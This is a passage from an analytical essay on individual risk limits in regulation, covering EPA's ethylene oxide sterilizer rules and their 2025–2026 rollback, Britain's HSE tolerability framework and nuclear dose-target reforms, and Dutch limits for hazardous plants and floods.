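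When a risk fell between the two levels, agencies generally regulated it if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved, and usually didn't if it cost more.

Regulators thus considered population risk, but gave it far less weight than the number of people exposed would imply. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 to each of 1,000 people would be expected to cause 0.1 cancers over their lifetimes, while a risk of one in a million to each of the 240 million Americans of the time would be expected to cause 240. The individual risks below which agencies never acted differed by a factor of 100 between these two populations, but the expected cancers at those levels differed by a factor of 2,400. If agencies had considered only the number of cancers, they would have tolerated a much higher individual risk in the small group or a much lower one in the whole population.

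The pattern describes what agencies chose to do, so it can't show that their choices were right. It does suggest that agencies were combining a risk ceiling with cost-weighing before EPA's 1989 benzene rule. But that rule set its presumptive ceiling at 1 in 10,000, a risk level at which agencies had never before acted to protect a small population.

### Ethylene oxide: the 2024 rule

Ethylene oxide gas sterilises medical equipment that heat or moisture would damage. According to EPA's *Final Amendments to Air Toxics Standards for Ethylene Oxide Commercial Sterilization Facilities* (2024), manufacturers and contractors use it on about half of all sterile medical devices in the United States, some 20 billion a year. The gas also causes cancer, and many of the country's nearly 90 commercial sterilising plants are close to homes and schools. People living near the plants therefore bear the risk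 of sterilising devices that benefit patients all over the country.

EPA carried out the risk review that section 112(f) requires in 2006 and found the existing standards sufficient. Ten years later it published a new assessment of the gas, with a potency figure about 60 times the one it had used in the review. In 2024 it reviewed the risk again and issued much stricter standards. EPA estimated their effect as follows:

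| | Before: actual emissions | Before: all permitted emissions | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIR, per million | 6,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| People with a risk above 100 in a million | 19,000 | 260,000 | 0 |
| People with a risk of at least 1 in a million | 8.5 million | 62 million | 0.7 to 1.4 million |
| Cancer cases a year | 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The "permitted" column shows what would happen if every plant emitted as much as the old standards allowed. Many emitted less, either by choice or because state or local rules required it.

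An MIR of 6,000 in a million is a lifetime risk of 1 in 167. This is 60 times EPA's benchmark and above the level at which agencies in Travis and colleagues' review always acted. EPA found the risk unacceptable in the first step. When it proposed the rule in 2023, it considered a package of controls that would have left the MIR at 400 in a million, but it preferred one that would lower it to 100 in a million. EPA calls the benchmark a presumption, but in this case it chose controls that met it.

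The limit on total cases in Approach B from 1989 would have led to a different result, accepting the plants' actual emissions because 0.9 cases a year is less than one. Cost-benefit analysis also counts against the rule if it uses actual emissions. EPA put the cost of the rule at $74 million a year. Against actual emissions, the rule prevents 0.7 to 0.8 cancers a year at about $92 million to $106 million each, far above the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses for preventing a death. It prevents almost 8 a year, at less than $10 million each, if the baseline is permitted emissions. Actual emissions are the better guide to the cancers the plants cause now, so the case for the rule depends heavily on whether the most exposed neighbours have a claim to protection that is just as strong when they are few.

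EPA said it expected no shortage of medical equipment, rather than arguing that the protection was worth one. EPA consulted the FDA about devices that only one plant sterilises or that were already scarce, relaxed some details of its proposal, and gave plants two or three years to comply. It reported that the controls were feasible and that some plants already used them.

### The exemptions

In July 2025 President Trump exempted some plants from the new rule for two years beyond its deadlines. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* puts the total at 41. Kann (2025), in *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules*, reported that some are in Georgia. The exempted plants must still comply with the older standards.

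The Clean Air Act allows a president to exempt sources from a standard for up to two years at a time, if the technology to meet it isn't available and the exemption is in the interests of national security. So Congress provided a way for a large public benefit to override the limit, but it gave the decision to the president and set conditions that aren't in EPA's two-step test.

EPA and the environmental law organisation Earthjustice disagree about whether the technology was available. In a press release, EPA (2026) said that the Biden administration had itself set up an exemption process in January 2025 because plants couldn't meet the standards in time. Earthjustice replies in *EPA Bows to Corporate Polluters, Abandons Duty to Protect Public* that EPA had already determined that plants could install effective and affordable controls. EPA's own figures at least partly support Earthjustice.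 Industry data showed that half of facilities already removed 99.9% of the gas from the vents of rooms where sterilised goods air out, which is the rule's strictest standard for those vents. But a plant that meets this standard can still have trouble capturing gas that escapes elsewhere in the building.

### The proposal to rescind the limit

In March 2026 EPA proposed to rescind its risk-based standards while keeping most of those based on available technology. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), EPA justified the proposal by arguing that it had no authority to carry out a second risk review and that it should not have relied on the 2016 potency figure.

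In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), EPA infers from the Clean Air Act that Congress authorised only one review of the remaining risk, which the agency completed in 2006. The Act requires EPA to review control technology at least every eight years, but to review the remaining risk within eight years of setting the first standards, and it doesn't mention repeating that risk review. In 2024 the agency had reasoned that requiring one review doesn't forbid a second, and that another section of the Act refers to the "revision" of risk-based standards. EPA now answers that this could mean revisions after a court defeat or a formal request for reconsideration.

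The contrast in the text is stronger evidence about what EPA must do than about what it may do. If the argument succeeds, it will affect far more than sterilising plants. The limit would protect people only against risks that scientists had recognised by the time of the single review, and EPA could not revisit it if they later found that a pollutant was 60 times as potent as they had thought. EPA says that it could still respond through the technology reviews, where it accepts higher costs for especially dangerous pollutants. But EPA considers costs from the start of a technology review, so the most exposed person would no longer have a limit on their risk that costs can't override.

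This argument does not depend on what the gas is used for. Some of these plants also fumigate spices, and the argument would be just as strong if that were all they did.

The argument about potency is closer to the purpose of the limit, since a lower potency would mean less danger to the neighbours. In an earlier analysis that it now cites, EPA found that a different dose-response model could have halved its potency estimate, and that using a central estimate instead of an upper bound could have cut it to a third. Together, the two changes could have made it up to five times lower. But dividing an MIR of 6,000 in a million by five leaves 1,200, still 12 times the benchmark. Texas regulators have published an estimate more than a thousand times lower than EPA's, which would be enough to make the plants' risk acceptable. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision to use its own figure over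 the Texas one in a rule for chemical plants. EPA has asked for comments on newer studies and says they could plausibly change its view.

### The appeal to patients' lives

EPA's public case is mostly about medical supplies. EPA (2026) says in a fact sheet that a secure domestic supply of critical devices is impossible without ethylene oxide. In its press release, EPA refers to "countless lives" that would be saved from infections caused by improperly sterilised equipment. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, likewise said that the 2024 rule threatened access to vital products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Ethylene Oxide Rollback Draws Industry Support, Environmental Pushback* (2026).

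No one disputes that the gas saves lives, but the 2024 rule doesn't ban it. The benefit of rescinding the standards is the number of patients who would otherwise die because plants closed or cut production while installing controls, and nobody could make up the difference. EPA has not estimated that number. It says it could not quantify the market effects, and it asks commenters whether the standards might restrict sterilising capacity at all. It does estimate that the proposal would save companies about $43 million a year and increase emissions by 7.8 tons a year.

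If shortages did occur, even mild ones could outweigh the cancers prevented. The 2024 rule prevents less than one cancer a year at actual emissions, so a shortage that killed one patient a year would take more lives than the rule saved. A cost-benefit analysis would therefore depend mainly on the missing estimate.

Under *Vinyl Chloride*, however, even a good estimate could not make the neighbours' risk acceptable in the first step, because EPA can't consider the activity's benefits there. It can consider them in the second step, but only to choose among standards that keep the risk acceptable. An administration that wants to put patients first needs another route, such as a presidential exemption, a new reading of the statute, a lower estimate of the risk or a new law. The Trump administration has used the first and proposed the next two, so the outcome depends partly on a legal argument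 in which patients play no part.

The people at greatest risk could lose the most protection under the proposal. In 2024 EPA calculated that, without the risk-based standards, technology standards for previously unregulated emissions would leave the maximum individual risk at 5,000 to 6,000 in a million. The actual figure could be lower because the proposal would also keep some tighter technology standards for other vents.

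Industry and environmental groups had both sued over the 2024 rule, and the court put their cases on hold while EPA reconsidered it. The Los Angeles Times expected a final decision in 2026. In June 2026, EPA's website listed the proposal but no final rule. Under the 2024 timetable, plants without an exemption had to meet the risk-based standards by 6 April 2026, and exempted plants have until April 2028.

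## British tolerability limits and the radiation dose limits behind them

Britain's limits on individual risk began with nuclear power. Radiation experts already had a system that reduced total harm and limited the dose to each person. In 1988 HSE built a similar system for the risk of death, and in 2001 it extended this framework to every industry it regulates. HSE's figures are guidelines that allow exceptions, whereas the radiation dose limits are law.

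### The three principles of radiation protection

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an expert body that recommends how to protect people from radiation. A memorandum by its then chairman, Roger Clarke, traces its three principles to recommendations from 1977:

1. **Justification.** Nobody should adopt a practice that exposes people to radiation unless it produces a net benefit.
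2. **Optimisation.** The likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and societal factors into account.
3. **Dose limits.** No individual's total dose from regulated sources should exceed a set limit.

Nearly all countries have adopted the limits that ICRP recommended in 1990. In Britain they are 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the Taskforce wrote for the British government. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose. Regulators assume that each one adds 0.005% to a person's chance of dying from cancer, however small the dose. This is the linear no-threshold model, the same straight-line assumption that EPA makes for benzene. It gives the following risks:

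| Source of dose | Dose | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual limit for workers | 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average resident of Cornwall, where there is more natural radon, in a year | 8.3 mSv | 1 in 2,400 |
| Average UK resident, in a year | 2.7 mSv | 1 in 7,400 |
| Annual limit for the public | 1 mSv | 1 in 20,000 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 mSv | 1 in 250,000 |

The public limit applies only to the dose that regulated activities add. The average resident's total dose is well above the limit because 99% of it comes from nature and medicine, which the limit doesn't cover. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) explains that patients have no dose limit because one would often do them more harm than good. In emergencies, ICRP (2007) uses "reference levels" instead of limits.

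Optimisation reduces the total harm but can leave one person with a large dose. Suppose a reactor needs a repair in a highly radioactive room. One experienced welder could do it and receive 60 mSv, or six welders could share the work and receive 12 mSv each. The six would receive more in total, 72 mSv, because each needs time to get in and out. Sending one welder causes fewer expected deaths, 0.003 instead of 0.0036, but his risk of death is 3 in 1,000, five times the risk to each of the six. The limit of 20 mSv requires the plant to share out the work.

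The other gap is that optimisation deals with one source at a time. Several plants might each keep their emissions as low as reasonably achievable, yet together give a large dose to a family living between them. Clarke therefore calls optimisation "source-related" and dose limits "individual-related". To leave room for other sources, ICRP recommends a lower figure, called a dose constraint, of no more than 0.3 mSv a year to a member of the public from a single planned source.

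ICRP says four ethical values underlie the system: doing good and avoiding harm, prudence, justice and dignity. Justice is the most obvious reason for sending six welders, because one welder would otherwise bear all the risk of a repair that benefits everyone who uses the electricity.

### From one power station to every workplace

In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield reported on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. He recommended that HSE, which regulated nuclear safety at the time, publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised 1992), and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applied the same approach to other industries.

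In the 2001 document, HSE combined the equity-based limit and the utility-based comparison of costs and benefits with a third, technology-based criterion, which requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. HSE thought the technology-based criterion was unrealistic on its own because it would require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a factory making medicines.

HSE divides risks into three regions:

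| Region | Annual risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below one in a million for anyone | Usually no further action, though the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

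Good technical practice matters in all three regions. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society is willing to live with a risk in return for certain benefits, if it is confident that someone is controlling the risk properly. The term doesn't mean that everyone exposed has agreed to the risk.

HSE describes a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death as the most that any substantial group of workers could just tolerate for a large part of their working lives. Over 40 years, this adds up to a 3.9% chance of death. For the public, who bear such risks because society as a whole benefits from the activity, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Over 70 years, this adds up to 0.7%, which is 70 times EPA's benchmark for air pollution, although that benchmark is for cases of cancer rather than deaths.

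The worker limit matches the risk from 20 mSv of radiation under the current model, and the public limit is twice the risk from 1 mSv. HSE says its limits reflect international agreements and that it derived them for the activities hardest to control. It justifies the lower boundary, one in a million, by comparing it with the average person's risk of death from all causes, about 1 in 100 a year. HSE also points out that activities with risks this small can save more lives than they take. Electricity, for example, kills a few people every year but also runs life-support machines and heats homes.

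### An ALARP decision

Most British risk regulation concerns risks below the limit. The law requires employers to reduce these risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists usually say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means much the same.

The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Court of Appeal held that a coal mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the extreme examples of spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees, which is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which obviously isn't.

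For cases in between, the test can be written as a formula. Let C be the cost of a measure, ΔD the expected deaths it prevents, v the value of preventing a fatality, and k the disproportion factor. The employer must adopt the measure unless

C > k × v × ΔD

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets k at 1. HSE gives no general formula for k, but says it can be larger when the initial risk is larger. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce says that people in the nuclear industry have taken k to be 10 for an installation at the top of the tolerable region and 1 for one at the bottom.

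Suppose a factory has 50 workers, each with a 5 in 10,000 annual risk of death, which is half the limit. The owner is considering an automatic barrier around the machinery and then a second barrier as a backup. Each would last 20 years. With v at £2 million and no discounting, the calculation is:

| | First barrier | Second barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker's annual risk before | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
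| Each worker's annual risk after | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths prevented over 20 years | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Value of preventing them | £800,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost | £3 million | £1 million |
| Cost divided by value | 3.75 | 10 |

Both barriers fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If an inspector thinks k should be 5 when the risk is 5 in 10,000 and 3 when it is 1 in 10,000, the owner must install the first barrier but not the second. The first costs £7.5 million for each death it prevents. Another inspector who chose a k of 3 at the start would require neither.

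If each worker's initial risk were 2 in 1,000, the owner would have to bring it below 1 in 1,000 or stop, however much that cost. In the formula, k rises as the risk approaches the limit and becomes infinite above it. ALARP therefore gives extra weight to people at high risk well before their risk reaches the limit, and this extra weight probably affects far more decisions than the limit does.

The formula does not include the value of what the factory makes, so a vaccine factory and a garden ornament factory would have to install the same barrier. The benefits of a product help explain why society tolerates the risk at all, but they normally play no part in deciding which precautions are reasonably practicable.

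Most employers never do this calculation. HSE usually compares a workplace with "relevant good practice", the precautions it recognises as satisfying the law. It expects calculations mainly where the hazard is great or the technology is new, and even then treats the result as one of several considerations.

The law on gross disproportion is also unsettled. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. The Taskforce found that lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, sees consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

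### How firm the limits are

Besides allowing exceptions, HSE calls its figures "merely guidelines" and doesn't intend to enforce them rigidly in all circumstances. It notes that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war. So although the equity-based criterion starts from unconditional rights, the limit HSE bases on it is conditional.

HSE also writes that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the annual risk of a fatal accident was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,438 in construction, and 1 in 388,565 in services. These are averages, and some workers face much more danger than others. But even if a tenth of the workers in farming and forestry bore all the risk, their annual risk would be about 1 in 1,300, still within the limit.

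Averages can be more misleading for the public. In the late 1990s the risk of death from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide was 1 in 1.51 million a year across Great Britain, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants were at much higher risk than average.

Another reason the limits rarely take effect is that HSE often objects to a hazard first because of its effect on society. HSE considers it intolerable for a major industrial site to have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills at least 50 people. It based this criterion on the installations at Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. Suppose an accident at a plant would kill 50 of its 1,000 neighbours, the wind would determine which 50, and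 each neighbour is equally likely to be killed. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 5,000 a year, each neighbour's annual risk is 1 in 100,000. The plant is then at the threshold of intolerable societal risk, although each person's risk is only a tenth of the individual limit.

For some dangerous chemicals, HSE set the limit according to what industry could achieve. In 2001 the maximum exposure limit for a substance with no known safe level was the concentration that was reasonably practicable in the activity where control was hardest. HSE placed this limit at the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable. Such a limit can force a careless employer to improve, but it can't rule out the most dangerous kind of work, because HSE chose a level that such work could meet.

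Dose limits in the nuclear industry are fixed, but limits on the risk from accidents are more flexible. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, calls a fixed dose limit a prescriptive duty in its guide to ALARP. An employer can't exceed 20 mSv by showing that a lower dose would be grossly expensive. According to the 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, an old plant may exceed ONR's accident risk limits if nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as it can. Otherwise inspectors should consider shutting the plant down. The draft also allows temporary periods of higher risk, for example during decommissioning, but warns inspectors about operators who keep extending them.

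### Houses near hazardous plants

HSE uses stricter figures when it advises local authorities on whether to allow new homes near chemical plants. It advises against most significant housing developments where a hypothetical resident's risk of death would be above 10 in a million a year, and doesn't object on safety grounds where the risk would be below one in a million. Between those levels, it considers how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. Schools, hospitals and old people's homes have different criteria.

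A resident of an existing house can therefore face a risk of up to 100 in a million a year before the activity exceeds the public limit, while HSE would object to new houses next door at a tenth of that risk. HSE's reason is that refusing permission for an unbuilt house costs little compared with making an existing site safer. The difference makes sense if the aim is to prevent deaths efficiently, but it is hard to explain if everyone has the same right to a certain level of protection. HSE only advises on new developments, whereas the Dutch limit for homes is binding.

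### The dispute over nuclear safety targets

In June 2025 HSE said that it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. The government had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. In its November 2025 report, the taskforce accepted that the framework could work well but argued that regulators and companies had become far too cautious in applying it.

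The Taskforce's main numerical complaint was about the lower benchmark. ONR divided HSE's one in a million risk by the 5% risk of death per sievert (1,000 mSv) to get 0.02 mSv a year for someone living near a nuclear site, which it called a "basic safety objective". This is about 1/135 of the average person's annual dose. Inspectors were supposed to use the objective to decide when to stop pressing for improvements, but the Taskforce found that companies and regulators treated it as a target.

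That comparison shows that the risk is small, but whether reducing it wastes money depends on what the reduction costs. The Taskforce's examples are better evidence. During the British assessment of one reactor design, the developer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If this means the public limit, the filters reduced the annual risk to a person receiving the full benefit by 5 in a billion. At £2 million per fatality prevented, that is worth one penny per person a year. The Taskforce also notes that ONR's predecessor lowered several dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. If better performance leads to stricter targets, regulators can keep tightening them long after the benefits have become negligible.

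The Taskforce recommended three main changes to the rules on risk:

- The government, not the regulators, should define which nuclear risks are tolerable, and risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should normally count as ALARP.
- Regulators should review their numerical targets and align them with international standards.
- Legislation should replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, taking into account whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity.

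The last of these would change the factory calculation. If "proportionate" meant that costs should not exceed benefits, the owner would no longer need either barrier. The value of the factory's products would also matter, because an expensive precaution might stop production. The Taskforce also wants the government to consider the benefits of nuclear power when defining tolerable risk. It estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and notes that burning gas also damages health.

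The UK government accepted all the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its detailed plans are more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), it promised an expert panel to define the terms of the tolerability framework for the nuclear industry. It ruled out changing the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model. It also said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas the Taskforce had wanted to drop the term.

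The government argues that the 0.02 mSv figure leads to safety upgrades with "no health benefits". This claim is inconsistent with keeping the linear model, under which every reduction in dose has some benefit. The defensible argument is that the benefits are too small to justify the cost.

The government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth when it carries out its functions, which could matter more than the numbers. ONR could then take account of benefits that ALARP decisions have mostly left out. The legal dose limits would not change, but an inspector might be more willing to accept a risk below them if the country needs the power station.

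In July, ONR (2026) proposed replacing the basic safety objectives with "regulatory focus levels", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements, and raising the level for people outside a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. Under the linear model, the annual risk at that level would rise from 1 to 5 in a million. ONR's draft still sets the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million, so the new dose level would no longer match it. ONR justifies 0.1 mSv by citing the doses around nuclear sites and how accurately they can be measured. It doesn't claim that the risk is lower than it had thought.

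Someone who received 0.1 mSv every year for 70 years would have a risk of 3.5 in 10,000. That is above the 1 in 10,000 that EPA uses as its presumptive ceiling for air pollution, but British inspectors would regard it as too low to pursue. The extra danger to the public would probably be small. If the annual dose to 10,000 people near a site rose from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv, the model predicts one additional death every 25 years. Raising the level also doesn't require any plant to emit more.

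ONR was waiting for the expert panel's findings before settling its risk framework, and planned to publish the final principles by the end of 2026. The panel was due to report in June. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late at the end of September, and that only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations had seen significant progress (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). The government still aimed to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to legislation (World Nuclear News, 2026, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*).

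Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object to the whole programme in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They argue that the government plays down safety risks and has never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. That comparison matters to the Taskforce's case because a reactor's benefit is smaller if the alternative to it is something other than gas.

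### Limits without optimisation

The United States may go further. On 23 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reads the order as a sign that the US intends to move away from both the linear model and the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, supported the call for prompt action in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025). The commission would still have to amend its own regulations to change the dose rules.

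A regulator that kept only dose limits, without optimisation, would have no reason to ask for improvements below them. Suppose 100 workers each receive 19 mSv a year under a limit of 20, and a shield would reduce their doses to 2 mSv. Under the linear model, the shield would prevent 0.085 deaths a year, worth about $1.2 million at the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. If the shield cost a few thousand dollars, optimisation would require the employer to install it, but the limit alone would not.

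Whether this is a serious loss depends on whether the linear model is right. Some critics think radiation does no harm below a threshold dose. If doses below 50 mSv a year were harmless, the shield would prevent no deaths, and a limit of 20 mSv would protect the workers completely without optimisation.

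## Dutch limits for industrial hazards, floods and gas extraction

A Dutch municipality may not allow new homes where a person's risk of being killed by an accident at a nearby chemical plant is above 1 in a million a year. A looser limit of 1 in 100,000 a year has applied to floods since 2017, and in 2015 the government adopted the same figure for earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen. The government had to weigh the Groningen norm against income from a gas field that earned the state hundreds of billions of euros.

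### One in a million near hazardous plants

According to Ruben Jongejan's doctoral thesis, *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), the Dutch government laid the foundations of its limit of one in a million a year in a policy document it sent to parliament in 1989. That risk is about 1% of the death rate in the age group least likely to die. Jongejan also cites a history that traces the figure to American cancer research. If that history is right, the Dutch took a number that American agencies apply to a lifetime and applied it to a single year.

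Officials originally chose how strict to make the limit through a rough national comparison of the benefits of lower risk with the costs, most of which the state would have to pay. Planners don't repeat that comparison for each plant.

The limit gained legal force in 2004, four years after a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede. Since 1 January 2024 it has been part of the rules under the Environment and Planning Act, in the Dutch government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (Environmental Quality Decree). The risk is that of the notional unprotected person. How firmly the figure binds a municipality depends on the building:

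| Type of building | Examples | Rule for municipal plans |
|---|---|---|
| Very vulnerable | Hospitals, care homes, primary schools | At most 1 in a million a year |
| Vulnerable | Homes, large offices | At most 1 in a million a year, or 1 in 100,000 for up to three years |
| Less vulnerable | Sports halls | Take 1 in a million a year into account |

Under the decree, a municipality must observe (*in acht nemen*) the limit for homes and hospitals, but only has to take account of (*rekening houden met*) the figure for sports halls, so it can depart from that figure if it has good reasons.

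Even the binding limit has exceptions. It doesn't protect people in buildings with a functional link to the hazardous activity. A municipality can also designate an industrial area as a risk zone, where the limit applies only at the boundary. Inside the zone, the municipality may permit offices or other vulnerable buildings that it considers necessary for the area, but it may not permit very vulnerable buildings. Most inland shipping routes are exempt, and wind farms with three or more turbines are exempt for now.

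The limit also applies to each activity separately. According to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide from the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a national network of safety specialists, planners add up the risks from different installations only within a single major-hazard site. The risk at a house between two unrelated plants can therefore legally be almost two in a million.

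### Accidents that kill many people

Dutch rules are much more flexible about societal risk. The government developed a numerical guideline for stations selling liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) and later applied it to other hazardous sites. For an accident that kills at least n people, the guideline was a frequency of no more than

1 in 1,000 × n<sup>2</sup> a year

The guideline probability was 1 in 100,000 for an accident with ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred and 1 in a billion for a thousand, so an accident ten times as deadly should be a hundred times as rare. The guideline was never a hard legal norm, and municipalities had some freedom in applying it.

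The 2024 rules rely less on this calculation. An evaluation found that the graphs of accident frequency against deaths meant little to politicians and the public, so the government introduced "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. In these areas a municipality must take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. It can comply by keeping buildings out, ensuring protective measures are in place, or limiting how many people are usually present. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024), a guide for planners in the province that includes the port of Rotterdam, tells authorities to describe the remaining risk so that it is clear what they are accepting.

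Suppose a developer wants to build homes for 1,000 people just outside the one-in-a-million contour, where a single accident could kill them all. The probability of that accident is 0.9 in a million a year, which is 900 times the old guideline for 1,000 deaths, but the municipality can approve the project if it justifies its decision. Another developer wants to build houses for ten people inside the contour, where the risk is 2 in a million a year. The municipality has to refuse, although the expected number of deaths is 45 times lower than in the first project.

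Jongejan would defend at least part of this arrangement. He argues that individual limits concern equity, whereas societal risk criteria concern efficiency, and that the efficient level of risk depends on the cost of reducing it at a particular site. A figure that suits LPG stations may be far too strict for a refinery. Officials tried to extend the figure to Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, but let the airport exceed it because compliance would have cost too much.

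This is a good argument against a uniform societal risk limit, but municipalities may not use their discretion efficiently. Jongejan himself points out that local politicians' interests can differ from society's. A municipality gains from new housing, while people far away share the shock of a disaster and may help to pay for it.

### The same number in Britain

British policy also uses the figure of one in a million a year, but as the bottom of the tolerable region, a hundredth of its limit for the public. In the Netherlands the figure is an upper limit, which a municipality can enforce by refusing a permit.

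Ale (2005) compares the two systems in *Tolerable or Acceptable* and warns that criteria with the same numerical value don't necessarily mean the same thing, because the countries' legal and political histories differ. He was surprised to find that the resulting land use and levels of risk were nevertheless very similar.

One possible explanation is that the strict Dutch limit, with little pressure to reduce risks below it, could produce much the same risks as the looser British limit with a lot of pressure. In Britain the duty to reduce risk applies well below the limit, and HSE advises against most large housing developments where the risk is a tenth of the limit. The Dutch also have a principle that risks should be as low as reasonably achievable, but Jongejan found plant owners and local authorities reluctant to reduce risks further than the legal limit requires.

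Two systems with similar overall results can still treat particular households differently. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that the Dutch criteria cover existing situations as well as new ones, while the British land-use criteria cover new development near existing plants. A family already living at a risk of 20 in a million would have had a stronger claim in the Netherlands, where that risk is 20 times the limit, than in Britain, where it is a fifth of the limit and the family would depend on what the plant could reasonably do to reduce it.

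### What happens below the limit

A binding contour gives plant owners and municipalities a reason to use up any gain in safety. In 2005 the LPG industry agreed with the government to put a heat-resistant coating on its tanker trucks, to make explosions less likely. The coating moved the one-in-a-million contours closer to the filling stations, so municipalities could build on the land between the old and new contours. Jongejan describes this as a free lunch for municipalities, which could take it as either more safety or more land.

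If they choose the land, new residents may face the same risk that kept houses away before. This isn't necessarily bad, since people need houses, but a technical improvement can then leave the highest individual risk unchanged and expose more people to it.

More broadly, Jongejan argues that a risk can be too low. He judges policies by their total costs and benefits, and says officials invoke "as low as reasonably achievable" only to demand reductions, even though it might sometimes be reasonable to let a risk rise. He also questions whether the polluter should always pay. If moving a few houses costs less than rebuilding a factory, requiring the factory to act wastes money. The government sometimes pays instead, as when it gave the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65 million to relocate its chlorine production, which ended regular chlorine transport by rail in 2006.

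He doesn't conclude that individual limits are inefficient. A limit can increase total welfare if people mind a concentrated risk more than in proportion to its size. For example, if the harm of living with a risk grows with the square of the risk, one person with a risk of 100 in a million suffers as much as 10,000 people in total with a risk of one in a million each, although the larger group has 100 times as many expected deaths. A rule that prevents the highest exposures could therefore do a lot of good at little cost.

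Jongejan's argument supports the limit mainly as a practical tool that planners can draw on a map, since a cost-benefit analysis could also give extra weight to high risks. He also reports that experts disagree about whether the limit is needed. Some think industry standards would keep individual risks very low anyway, while others expect risks to rise sharply without the limit.

### Dikes and the strictest of three tests

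Dutch flood policy started from cost-benefit analysis and added an individual limit later. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the government appointed the Delta Committee to prevent another. The committee compared the cost of stronger dikes with the losses they would prevent. This put the best flood probability for Central Holland, the most valuable area, at 8 in a million a year, according to PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. The committee recommended dikes that could withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, assuming that the dikes would have some strength to spare and that a flood would not cause the maximum damage.

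When Jongejan wrote in 2008, Dutch law still set no limit on individual flood risk. He expected most people's risk to be around 1 in 100,000 a year or less if the dikes met their standards. If an area floods once in 1,000 years and a flood kills 1% of the people there, each person's annual risk is 1 in 100,000. But risks varied considerably behind the same ring of dikes, and many dikes did not meet their standards.

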